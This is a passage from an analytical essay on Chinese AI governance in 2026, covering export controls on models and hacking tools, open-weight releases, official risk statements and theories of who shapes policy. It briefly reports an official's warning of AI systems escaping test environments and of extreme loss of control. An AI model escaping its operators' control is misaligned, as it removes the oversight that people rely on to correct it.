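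The warnings probably had more effect inside institutions, since bank employees have to follow their employer's notices and UCAS told its users exactly which settings to change. But no one has published counts of installations before and after the warnings, so even this is a guess. Most of the official advice was about using OpenClaw safely, so the number of unprotected copies would measure its success better than the number of users.

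### Two months instead of five years

The Party press began its campaign against recommendation algorithms in December 2016, and the CAC's rules took effect more than five years later, in March 2022. For OpenClaw, TC260 had a draft guide ready 54 days after the first warning, and the joint guidelines came out 38 days later.

This comparison exaggerates the change, because the algorithm rules were a binding regulation and almost everything officials published about OpenClaw was advice. A warning needs no consultation, new legal powers or agreement between ministries, and MIIT's database and CNCERT routinely publish them. The CAC had also moved quickly before, issuing its 2019 rule on fabricated video about three months after the Zao app appeared.

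The subject was easier too. The algorithm rules had threatened large companies' profits, but nobody in government or industry objected to preventing password theft. TC260's staff could also build on a standard on agent security that they were already drafting.

Officials could summon ByteDance's managers over Toutiao and have the app removed from stores, but OpenClaw had no Chinese owner to punish. It was foreign, free and open source, and its creator had gone to work for OpenAI. Officials instead had to influence users, employers and cloud providers, and advice was the quickest way to reach all three. Under the May guidelines, agents in sensitive industries may face compulsory measures, including filing, testing and product recalls, but the CAC and the regulators of each industry will decide where these apply.

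## Open-weight models and calls to slow AI development, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 Chinese officials had to take positions on China's own AI industry as well as on foreign programs like OpenClaw. Chinese developers were giving away the weights of some very capable models, which helped China abroad but might also help criminals. Meanwhile, American AI executives were calling for the world to develop AI more slowly. Ministries, companies and scholars all took positions on one or both issues between September and early December.

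### Why publish the weights

Chinese startups have good business reasons to publish their weights. DeepSeek's open releases brought it worldwide attention, and Graham Webster of DigiChina argues in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that such attention can help a young company attract investors and staff. He also points to China's chip shortage, which makes it hard for developers to serve many users while training their next model. Publishing the weights lets users run the model on their own chips.

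The state benefits in other ways. Webster thinks foreigners who build on Chinese models may look more kindly on China and send business to its cloud companies. Cheap, capable models also threaten American companies that charge high prices for theirs. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, open models support China's chip industry and bring Chinese technical standards to developing countries. The Trivium China Podcast traces the policy to a hope, about 15 years old, that China could build technology people abroad would want as an alternative to America's. A Caixin headline lists open-source AI among five initiatives Xi proposed for BRICS cooperation.

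The remaining arguments are about research and security. Developers can build on published models instead of starting again, and *Beyond the Binary*, a report on how to release advanced models, credits openness with "breakthrough research". In October, Moonshot said that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

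### Why hold them back

The main objection to releasing model weights is that nobody can take back a published model, and others can train it to ignore its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore recommends releasing weights only when credible evidence shows that the developer can reduce the risks. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) points out that the popularity of Chinese models exposes the limits of safeguards that only the developer controls.

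This objection becomes more serious as Chinese models improve. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon change its rules, because models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.2 were approaching the frontier.

Chinese scholars and officials who raise these dangers have mostly asked for conditions on release. Zhang Linghan wanted open-source developers to earn their legal exemptions by documenting risks and fixing weaknesses. TC260's latest framework lists the faults of open and closed models side by side. The Jamestown Foundation thinks officials may adopt "tiered governance", which would presumably mean stricter rules for more capable models. Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan took part in a July forum in Shanghai where open weights were a main subject, according to Concordia AI, the forum's organiser.

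In an essay that September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, criticised open-source agents such as OpenClaw because outsiders could take over users' devices and obtain their data. But he also listed closed-source ecosystems among the methods that "certain countries" use to hold back other countries' technology.

Some officials seem to have had a different reason to restrict exports. China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain* argues that the state wants to control the leverage China gains if the world builds on Chinese models. It cites a Reuters report that officials had discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary Chinese AI technology a national security offence and placing new limits on who may fund Chinese AI startups.

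### The October export controls

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Another 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine. The official text lists the commerce ministry's Bureau of Security and Control as the issuing office, so the bureau probably wrote most of it (商务部, 2026).

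A ministry spokesperson explained the draft in answers to reporters' questions, which the finance site JRJ republished. China would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies, including software that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. It would restrict the other 26, including AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Companies can export restricted technologies with a licence.

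Suppose a Chinese company's model is on the restricted list. The draft would treat the company's options very differently:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Counts as an export, but with an automatic licence |
| Lets foreign customers use the model through an app, website or API (a connection to the company's own servers) | Outside the controls |
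| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Counts as an export, but may get an automatic licence |
| Installs it locally for a foreign customer in other ways | Needs an export licence |
| Has already published the technology before the rule applies | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson said automatic licences would let companies export almost as soon as they reported what they were exporting. Even so, companies would need a state licence to publish weights, and officials could later make that licence harder to get. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but is showing that it can.

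The ministry's explanation leaves unclear whether a general coding model that is also very good at writing malware would count as a restricted large model, which the company could publish with an automatic licence, or as banned malware technology. For the most capable models, this classification may matter more than anything in the table.

The announcement's registration rule took effect at once. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and give the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. They must also register if the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity, so the rule should give officials warning of a foreign takeover of an AI startup. The public had until 15 November to comment on the list.

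The spokesperson presented the AI controls as a way to keep AI *anquan*, controllable and "always under human control", a phrase Xi used in July. *Anquan* can mean safety or security, but here it mostly means security, because the examples are attacks on essential infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. The spokesperson also used "loss of control" to mean technology spreading to the wrong people, rather than AI escaping its operators. The solar controls cover large polysilicon plants, where human control is not in question. They suggest that protecting China's industrial lead was one of the aims, although the ministry says the revision is routine.

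Companies had an unusually well-documented chance to influence this draft. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry began closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in June, and that the NDRC was also involved. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. A group of legal scholars had also put forward a proposal. In October the spokesperson confirmed that the ministries had asked research institutes and industry bodies to assess the plan and had listened to major companies, but did not name the companies.

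The draft is much closer to the mild end of that range. Its exemptions closely match how Chinese companies sell AI abroad, which suggests officials took advice from people who knew the business. But no published record shows which exemptions companies asked for.

Eight days after the announcement, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November. It said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data because it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot must have chosen the data before it trained the model, and so probably before the announcement, even though the removal looks like a response to the draft controls. It may have heard about the talks or had its own worries.

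Z.AI's GLM-5.3 weights became public around the time of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The company had already been planning a staged release in September, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

### Amodei's proposal and China's answer

In mid-September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for "worldwide pacing of the frontier", a coordinated slowdown in work on the most capable models. He said this would require China's cooperation. But he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and continued to support American controls on chip exports, according to The News International.

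China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. State media called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told reporters that China saw AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not risk it after spending years catching up.

Beijing's refusal is easy to understand. Amodei was asking China to slow down while it was behind, and he supported chip controls that would help keep it behind. Even a Chinese official who shared all his fears about AI could have refused, so the refusal reveals little about how seriously the government takes the danger. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee warned against unrestrained AI competition, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

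The proposal had little support in Washington either. President Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" and attempts to constrain the technology a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. Before Xi's visit that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin published his essay on 13 September, at about the time of Amodei's proposal, in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. It is one of the fullest public accounts of AI risk from China's security services. He set out six risks, according to an extract on JRJ:

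1. **Political security.** Hostile forces can use fake video, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against one another. More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June.
2. **Cyberattacks.** Models such as Anthropic's Mythos make it much cheaper and easier to find vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence services use AI to collect data, and Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products.
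4. **Monopoly.** Certain countries use sanctions lists, technical standards and closed ecosystems to hold back everyone else.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms can amplify prejudice, and the law struggles to decide who is responsible for an automated decision.
6. **War.** AI is changing how armies find targets and make decisions, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

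None of the essay's six headings is about people losing control of an AI system. Most of the dangers it describes come from foreign governments, spies or other hostile people, as one might expect from the head of an intelligence service. *Anquan* here nearly always means security.

Chen's remedy, as Lee (2026) summarises it in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, is stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more Chinese technology. It does not include slower development, and the last measure would require China to develop AI faster, at least in areas where it depends on other countries.

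A CAC official had given a different list 12 days earlier. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the agency's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five kinds of risk at a press conference, as the state broadcaster 央视新闻 reported in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). One was extreme loss of control, which she said was beginning to appear. She mentioned recent escapes from test environments, like those TC260's framework would list later that month, and called for high vigilance. She also said that AI was making it easier for people to enter sensitive fields such as biology and genetics.

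Wang and Chen shared some complaints. She accused individual countries of using export controls to create barriers and of producing false test reports to discredit other countries' models. The second complaint could hinder any joint work on testing, because Chinese officials may dismiss a bad result from a foreign laboratory as propaganda.

### Scholars who want coordination

Several Chinese experts want countries to work together on AI risk without necessarily slowing AI development. Yao and Xue have signed international statements on the subject, as described earlier. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, warned of a "reckless race to the bottom" in a Time opinion article titled *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He was mainly trying to persuade Americans who use China's supposed indifference to safety as a reason to race ahead.

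His colleague Gabriel Wagner responded more directly to the September dispute. He said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, and pointed to the sections on agents, cyberattacks and self-improving AI in TC260's newly published framework. Concordia AI promotes such cooperation, so it has reasons to emphasise the overlap, but the framework does cover these subjects.

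The idea of coordination extends beyond people with foreign colleagues. On 1 December Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial research institute, wrote in the People's Daily that AI risks cross borders. He wanted countries to cooperate on risk assessment, technical standards, safety tests and emergency response, and share information about risks. He said China should do this while protecting its national security and development interests. At home, he wanted close monitoring of high-risk systems and people ready to take over from them.

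Zhang's article closely follows Xi's July speech, so it is better evidence of what the Party press finds acceptable than of independent pressure on the leadership. But it shows that international safety work could still be discussed after officials rejected Amodei's plan. None of these experts is reported to have endorsed the plan. They want countries to cooperate on tests, warnings and emergencies, which would let development continue at its present speed.

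### Is the debate about control and speed?

In an essay, Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that studies technology and national security, writes that Americans argue about safety and speed, or how fast to build models compared with how well anyone can test and secure them. In Lee's view, Chinese officials are mainly torn between speed and control, meaning the Party's command over information, data and social order. They also care at least as much about how fast people adopt AI as about how fast developers improve it.

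Lee says the MSS and the CAC favor control and the NDRC and MIIT favor speed, but acknowledges that the two camps overlap. A smaller group concerned with frontier risks, including parts of the science ministry, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics, appears to have much less power.

Chen's essay supports this account well. He began with political security, and Lee quotes his worry about "public-opinion warfare". He also warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader might cause unrest. Earlier cases also support the account, since the CAC began with content and most of the tests in its chatbot rules still concern it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly warned that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from that of other countries.

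The division into camps works less well for what the ministries did during 2026:

| Body | Lee's placement | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MSS | Control | Chen's essay on six risks, with no call to slow down |
| CAC | Control | Warned of extreme loss of control; signed guidelines that promote agents as well as regulate them |
| NDRC | Speed | Promised an AI law and *anquan* standards |
| MIIT | Speed | Its vulnerability database issued the first official warning about OpenClaw |
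| Science ministry | Partly in the frontier-risk group | Co-signed the draft export controls |
| Commerce ministry | In neither camp | Drafted controls on hacking tools, with automatic licences for open releases |

Nearly every body on the list promotes AI in some ways and restrains it in others. The commerce ministry's draft is hard to explain as an attempt to control what Chinese people read, since it concerns technology leaving the country. Wang Lihong's warning also fits this theory poorly, because the CAC is supposed to be the agency most concerned with political control. Lee recognises that the CAC's work covers frontier risks but treats them as secondary. Lee may be right about the agency's daily work, but understates how far its public position had moved by September.

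Sheehan suggested an alternative on ChinaTalk in May. He thinks China deals with a new technology in three stages: "control, harness, govern". Officials first secure their hold on information, then spread the technology through the economy, and only then turn to its wider effects. With the internet, they cracked down on influential bloggers, then launched the Internet Plus campaign, and later passed privacy laws and went after monopolies. With AI, Sheehan dates the first stage from 2021 to 2023. AI+ is the second, and the April rules on chatbots that imitate people mark the start of the third.

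Sheehan's version better explains why the CAC could worry about Toutiao's headlines in 2017 and about agents escaping from test environments in 2026. It also led him to expect that security, cyberattacks and jobs would come next, and officials spoke about all three that autumn. But the stages overlap, since Chen was still putting political security first.

"Debate" may also be too strong a word for what Lee describes. Chen wants more domestic technology, and NDRC officials want a law and safety standards. No ministry is known to have argued publicly for slower development, and Lee finds little sign of support for restraint in the military's public writing. The ministries may disagree sharply about priorities in private, but in public they mostly say that China can control AI and still develop it quickly.

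### Who speaks for China to the United States

The Chinese and American governments held their first official dialogue on AI in 2024. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under President Biden, recalled on ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the idea "a cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls. It agreed when it saw that the world expected the two countries to lead and that it would give up little by talking.

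According to Sheehan, the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation in 2024. The science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission also took part. He believes the American side consisted of the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

The Trump administration initially had no interest in continuing talks with China. Gewirtz thinks it changed its mind in spring 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos, which showed that models could already do dangerous things. Trump and Xi agreed that May to start a new dialogue. Sheehan's impression was that the Americans had pushed harder for it, although he had no inside information. Concordia AI described Chinese experts' reaction as cautiously optimistic.

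China had not announced its lead when Sheehan wrote about the agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent appeared to be the American lead, which made Vice-Premier He Lifeng, his usual counterpart in economic talks, the obvious choice. He Lifeng once ran the NDRC, so Sheehan thought the NDRC could lead the delegation below him. The foreign ministry's arms control department was another strong possibility. Vice-Minister of Finance Liao Min had reportedly helped arrange the talks, although his ministry does little work on AI.

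During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told the broadcaster that the summit had achieved no major breakthrough but had created working groups that might stop disputes from getting worse.

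In May Sheehan had expected very little from a hotline, so the incident channel went further than he predicted, at least on paper. He had hoped only for regular technical talks about how each country tests its models. CBS News and Lee both wrote in September, so they report that the two sides promised to meet by November but not whether they did.

Several of the Chinese bodies most involved in this autumn's disputes were missing from the 2024 list. The MSS did not take part, although it has a role in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. The police and commerce ministries, the armed forces, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and all companies that build models were also absent. CNCERT could have been represented only through the CAC.

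Some of these absences are normal in diplomacy. Governments rarely send intelligence officers or private companies to official talks. China has traditionally sent state bodies rather than Party ones, so the foreign affairs commission's presence was more surprising than the MSS's absence. But the absences could matter for an incident channel. If a Chinese AI agent attacked an American hospital, the diplomats would need to reach the developer and CNCERT quickly to find out what was happening and how to stop it.

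Criminal misuse may be the easiest subject for China and America to discuss. Sheehan suggested in May that China worried less than America about terrorists and other groups outside government obtaining dangerous AI, but called the idea "half-baked". Gewirtz disagreed. Five months later, the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson named "non-state actors" among those who must not obtain AI that writes malicious code, and said China wanted to work with other countries against the spread of such technology.

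## Competing accounts of how much these actors matter

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much anyone below China's top leaders can change policy. Most of their explanations fit the milder generative AI rules of 2023, so that case can't show which is right. The explanations differ more on when outsiders, meaning people with no formal power over a decision, are likely to influence it.

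### Bargaining between agencies

The most durable explanation is "fragmented authoritarianism", which Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed in their 1988 book *Policy Making in China*. Beijing sets a policy but needs ministries and provinces to carry it out, each with its own goals and resources. Leaders therefore have to negotiate with them and adjust the policy to suit them, so policy usually changes in small steps.

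The original theory was about officials. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, extended it to journalists, campaign groups and officials with only a marginal role in a policy. He argued that they could act as policy entrepreneurs if government bodies disagreed and they could describe the issue in a way that won allies. He compared three disputes over dams in south-west China:

| Dam project | How opponents presented the issue | Outcome |
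|---|---|---|
| Yangliuhu | A threat to a 2,000-year-old irrigation system, part of China's heritage | Sichuan province cancelled it in August 2003 |
| Nu River | Damage to the environment, against the promise of economic development | Premier Wen Jiabao suspended it in February 2004; still undecided in 2009 |
| Pubugou | Unfair compensation for people who had to move | Protests delayed construction by a year; police then cracked down |

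The appeal to heritage at Yangliuhu gave the Cultural Relics Bureau a legitimate reason to join an argument about electricity. On the Nu River, a worried environmental official worked with activists, who helped find scientists to speak against the dams. The residents at Pubugou had some sympathetic journalists and local officials at first, but lost their support after tens of thousands of people occupied the site and the government began to treat the dispute as a threat to social stability.

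If Mertha is right, outsiders should do best when agencies disagree, when one agency can take up the outsiders' cause, and when the outsiders avoid open protest. The AI cases fit this fairly well. Angela Zhang describes the NDRC, MIIT and MOST as "countervailing forces" against the CAC's strict proposals in 2023, so critics of the draft had potential allies inside the government. Journalists and sociologists got a clause for delivery riders into the algorithm rules, while the police detained a man who had organised the riders.

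A victory by outsiders with no ally in the government would count against the theory, as would a sweeping policy that leaders pushed through without concessions to the ministries. Xi's centralised style makes such a policy more likely than it was in 1988. The Japan Forum on International Relations' *Policy process under Xi Jinping's administration* looked for an example in his programme to combine military and civilian industry. Xi created a Party commission for the programme in 2017 and chaired it himself. The evidence was inconclusive because the planning agency, the military and other bodies still seemed to want different things. The theory is hard to refute this way, since its supporters can cite almost any compromise during implementation as evidence for it.

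### Swings between lax and harsh regulation

Angela Zhang puts more weight on timing. Her book *High Wire* (2024) describes Chinese technology regulation as a "dynamic pyramid" marked by hierarchy, volatility and fragility. She explained how these are connected in an interview, *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix, 2024). Regulators answer to the leaders above them, so they do very little while the leaders favour an industry or their wishes are unclear. Once the leaders clearly want tighter control, regulators compete to show loyalty and do too much. Bad news gets lost or distorted on its way up, so the leaders learn about the damage late and then reverse course abruptly.

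Zhang's main example is the crackdown that began in 2020. On Christmas Eve that year, the antitrust regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating Alibaba, whose shares then fell more than 13% in a day. When the regulator fined the company four months later, the shares rose 7%, because investors had feared worse. Zhang thinks the regulator meant the announcement to hurt Alibaba's reputation.

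Specialists disagree about why the crackdown happened. In an excerpt from the book, Zhang says critics stress Party politics and the leadership's desire for control, while supporters see an overdue attempt to restrain powerful companies. She thinks both have a point. If the critics are mostly right, better technical arguments from companies would have made little difference.

If Zhang is right, companies and scholars who want looser rules will succeed when leaders want growth and fail during a crackdown, however good their arguments are. Regulators will ignore warnings about a new danger until it is obvious. Gradual tightening in response to early warnings, without a crisis or a clear order from the top, would be evidence against her account.

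In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang predicted that the lax treatment of AI "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow". China has since added labelling rules, standards and rules on companion chatbots one at a time, and officials published warnings about OpenClaw within weeks of the craze. This looks more like steady adjustment than a swing from lax to harsh regulation. But she didn't say when the crisis would come, so a harsh crackdown in a few years could still prove her right.

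Yukyung Yeo's review of *High Wire* also leaves open whether generative AI will follow the same cycle. Yeo questions Zhang's view that the CAC lacks capacity, given the agency's political power. She also doubts that American caution about regulation will make China cautious, because the CAC already controls online content strictly.

### Parents and customers

In *State, society, and market* (2025), Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu argue that foreign scholars exaggerate the state's role, and that officials, companies and the public "co-produce" the rules. They studied the protection of children online and the control of content.

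China began to limit the time children spend on online games in 2005, and later extended similar controls to short videos and generative AI. Chen and Xu attribute these limits mainly to worried parents, since children's screen time doesn't threaten the Party. Companies have also added their own rules. In 2021 ByteDance limited verified Douyin users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocked them between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Tencent and Kuaishou helped write a 2022 guide to children's apps that use AI.

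Chen and Xu's most striking example on content is a video blogger with millions of followers. In February 2024 she claimed that staff at a Paris restaurant had handed her a Chinese pupil's lost homework. Journalists and internet users searched for the pupil and found that he didn't exist. The police imposed an administrative penalty, but the big platforms went further and banned her permanently, ending an income estimated at 20 million yuan a year or more. Chen and Xu see no political motive. They think advertisers don't want to be associated with dishonesty, so platforms have a commercial reason to be stricter than the law.

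Chen and Xu's account suggests that outsiders should succeed when many ordinary people want the same thing and companies would lose business by ignoring them. The account would be weaker if the state regularly overruled strong public demands on everyday subjects, or if companies dropped their own restrictions as soon as officials lost interest.

Neither of their subjects is a hard test, because the public and the state mostly wanted the same thing. ByteDance introduced its time limits a year after the legislature added a chapter on online protection to the law on minors. Chen acknowledges in Northeastern University's *AI governance is not just top-down in China, research finds* (2026) that companies regulate themselves both to avoid trouble with the government and to keep parents happy. It is hard to tell how much each reason matters when both lead to the same decision.

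The generative AI rules pose a similar problem. The April 2023 draft required providers to prevent all users from becoming addicted, while the final text mentions only minors. Chen and Xu connect this to China's long history of protecting children online. But companies also had reason to want the change, because it relieved them of a duty towards adults. Chen and Xu don't identify who asked for it.

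Chen and Xu accuse other scholars of confirmation bias, of noticing whatever strengthens the state and leaving out the rest. The warning is fair, but Chen and Xu chose subjects in which public and private actors "visibly interact", which carries a similar risk. They leave politically sensitive subjects for separate study. Chen also accepts that the power of non-state actors needs further research, so the paper is better evidence that these actors take part in policymaking than that they prevail.

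### Companies first, ministries later

In their 2019 article *China's AI trajectory is set by entrepreneurs and international collaboration*, Paul Triolo and Matt Scott argued that "companies lead, and then the government supports their growth". SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Malong had all started by 2014 and were already doing well when ministries drafted the 2017 AI plan.

They were explaining how the industry developed, not how officials write regulations. Still, if they are right, a company's best way to influence policy is to build something successful and let officials adjust policy afterward. DeepSeek fits this pattern, since its success seems to have surprised China's leaders, who then invited prominent AI founders to high-level meetings.

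However, a company's founding date doesn't show that it succeeded without the state. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China set up its system of government venture capital in 2005 and created an average of 238 new funds a year between 2013 and 2018. Zhang cites studies that found government contracts and data were pivotal to the rise of Chinese facial recognition companies. SenseTime and Megvii were leaders in that market. The 2017 plan didn't create these companies, but public money and public customers may have helped them well before it.

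What happened after Triolo and Scott's article came out also seems to count against their view. Zhang says the crackdown drove investors out of consumer technology and towards "hard tech", which the state preferred. This suggests that officials can push the industry away from profitable work, and that entrepreneurs may decide what gets built only as long as leaders let them.

### Party goals, with experts filling in the details

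Another view is that the Party sets a policy's goals and experts help decide how to achieve them. Sheehan's policy funnel is compatible with this division of labour, although he allows ideas to move in both directions. Carnegie adds that experts get more influence when China's leaders feel technologically weak and loosen the rules to promote growth, but that leaders reassert control when they feel strong.

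Zhang also describes a cycle, but she blames poor information inside a hierarchy, while Carnegie puts more weight on the leaders' view of China's strength. If Zhang is right, scholars could reduce the swings by getting accurate warnings to top leaders sooner, but on Carnegie's account those leaders might tighten the rules even if they were well informed.

If Carnegie is right, outsiders should be able to influence the means of policy but not its ends, and should have the most influence when the economy is weak and Chinese AI is behind. In 2023, critics got the accuracy requirement softened, but the ban on politically dangerous content survived. Carnegie suggests that officials may also have decided that chatbots were less of a threat than social media, because a chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user while a viral post can reach millions.

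The best evidence against this theory would be a case where experts changed the Party's goals. Loss of control over AI is the strongest candidate, because scientists warned about it years before Xi did, but the influence of CnAISDA and its founders on the leadership is disputed. The strict April 2023 draft also fits the theory poorly. Carnegie attributes it to the regulator's old habits, which is plausible but makes the theory less useful for predicting what an agency will do next.

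Policy after early 2025 is harder to predict from the theory, as Carnegie acknowledges, because DeepSeek's success restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese AI while the economy remained weak. There have since been signs of both support and tighter control. The state has encouraged the use of DeepSeek's models throughout the economy, and some of the company's staff have reportedly had to surrender their passports.

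### Two sceptical arguments

In September 2025, Geopolitechs judged that Chinese AI governance had entered a calmer phase after a few years of enthusiasm. Academics were still debating intensely, but officials had become more cautious, and many of the discussions seemed to have little influence on policy. The CAC was working through TC260, the standards committee, instead of rushing out more binding rules on AI.

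The fate of the scholars' AI laws supports this. But Geopolitechs gives an impression rather than a systematic study, and its claim is narrower than it first appears. The same article says that TC260 collected views from across the AI community when it wrote its first safety framework. Scholars may therefore have lost influence as public commentators while engineers and researchers gained it as committee members. The CAC has since returned to binding rules, with an April 2026 regulation on chatbots that imitate people, including the AI companions that Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, calls "a new mass phenomenon". This gives academics more official drafts to try to change, though it doesn't show that they influenced the rules.

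China Media Project cautions that when officials use an expert's word in a document, they may mean something else by it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", and Sheehan had argued that the official use of *anquan* was beginning to include international concerns about existential risk. China Media Project replied that the state's idea of *anquan* puts political security first. One set of sample questions for testing chatbots treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

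The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which is a serious objection to measuring influence by counting how often officials mention AI safety. A scientist could persuade the Party to call for more *anquan*, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could then spend the money allocated for it on filtering political content.

There are two partial answers to China Media Project's argument. It was made in July 2025, before TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle in its framework. Chen and Xu, responding to the wider literature, point out that China's rules on "undesirable" content also cover gore, horror and vulgarity, which have little to do with protecting the Party. But China Media Project was arguing about priorities, and the pass marks in TC260's chatbot test still support its view of them.

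### What researchers can't see

Internal reports are probably the most important missing evidence. Mertha's work on the dams shows how much their absence matters. Drawing on about 80 interviews, he could follow the Nu River campaign in detail from activists to officials. But his only account of how environmental issues reached the State Council, which Wen led, was a rumour that one of the premier's secretaries had a close contact in the environmental movement. Even a leaked report might not settle such a question. If Zhang is right that information gets distorted on its way up, what a leader heard may differ from what a scholar wrote.

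Chen and Xu worked mainly from laws, standards, company policies and published research, which are relatively easy to find. These documents show what officials adopted and who signed it, but not whose views prevailed. Officials may also publish a consultation or a supportive article after they have made a decision. Zhang describes Chinese laws as compromises between agencies and other interests, and the text of a compromise doesn't usually show who gave way.

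Interviews can fill some of these gaps, but the people who agree to talk decide what to disclose. An adviser has reason to remember that the regulator took her advice, and an official may want a decision to seem more consultative than it was. Access can also influence theories. Lieberthal wrote in *The "Fragmented Authoritarianism" Model and Its Limitations* that the reforms of the late 1970s gave scholars unprecedented access to government agencies. Researchers who spend their time with bureaucrats will probably hear a lot about bargaining between bureaucracies and much less about what the Politburo wanted.

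Some of the best-informed sources also take part in the events they describe. The clearest case is Concordia AI, which tests models and helps with standards as well as reporting on both. Its involvement is partly why it knows so much, but it also wants foreigners to believe that China takes AI safety seriously. China Media Project notes that two scientists who helped draft the chatbot standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer.

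These sources may still be right, but several of them may rely on the same few people, which is hard to avoid in such a small field. If Concordia AI and a foreign think tank agree that officials are listening to scientists, both may be repeating one adviser's opinion rather than confirming each other.

### How a shared phrase can mislead

Researchers who can't see internal papers often infer that a scholar influenced a regulation because the same idea appears in both the scholar's article and the regulation. The generative AI rules are an example of how this inference can be wrong.

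Zhang Linghan warned in the title of an article that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security (*anquan*). The final text, unlike the April draft, gives development and security "equal emphasis". A reader comparing the three texts might conclude that Zhang, a well-connected scholar, had changed the regulator's mind.

The article can't have done so, because Angela Zhang's footnote dates it to 14 July 2023, the day after the CAC published the final rules. Zhang Linghan was commenting on a finished text. The phrase was also already common in Party circles, so the drafters could have got the idea there without reading any scholar's work.

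The article's publication date doesn't rule out that she made the same argument to officials in private before July. But an earlier article wouldn't have proved her influence, because even if she had published it in May, she might have picked up the phrase from officials who were already revising the draft.

Chen and Xu write that the adoption of Tencent's term "deep synthesis" is seen as "a major achievement by Chinese tech giants", but how the term reached the drafters is unknown.

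The seven scholars who wanted to limit security assessments in 2023 have a stronger claim to influence, because their proposal was specific and on record before the final text came out. But officials might have thought of the change themselves or heard it from a ministry that wanted the same thing.
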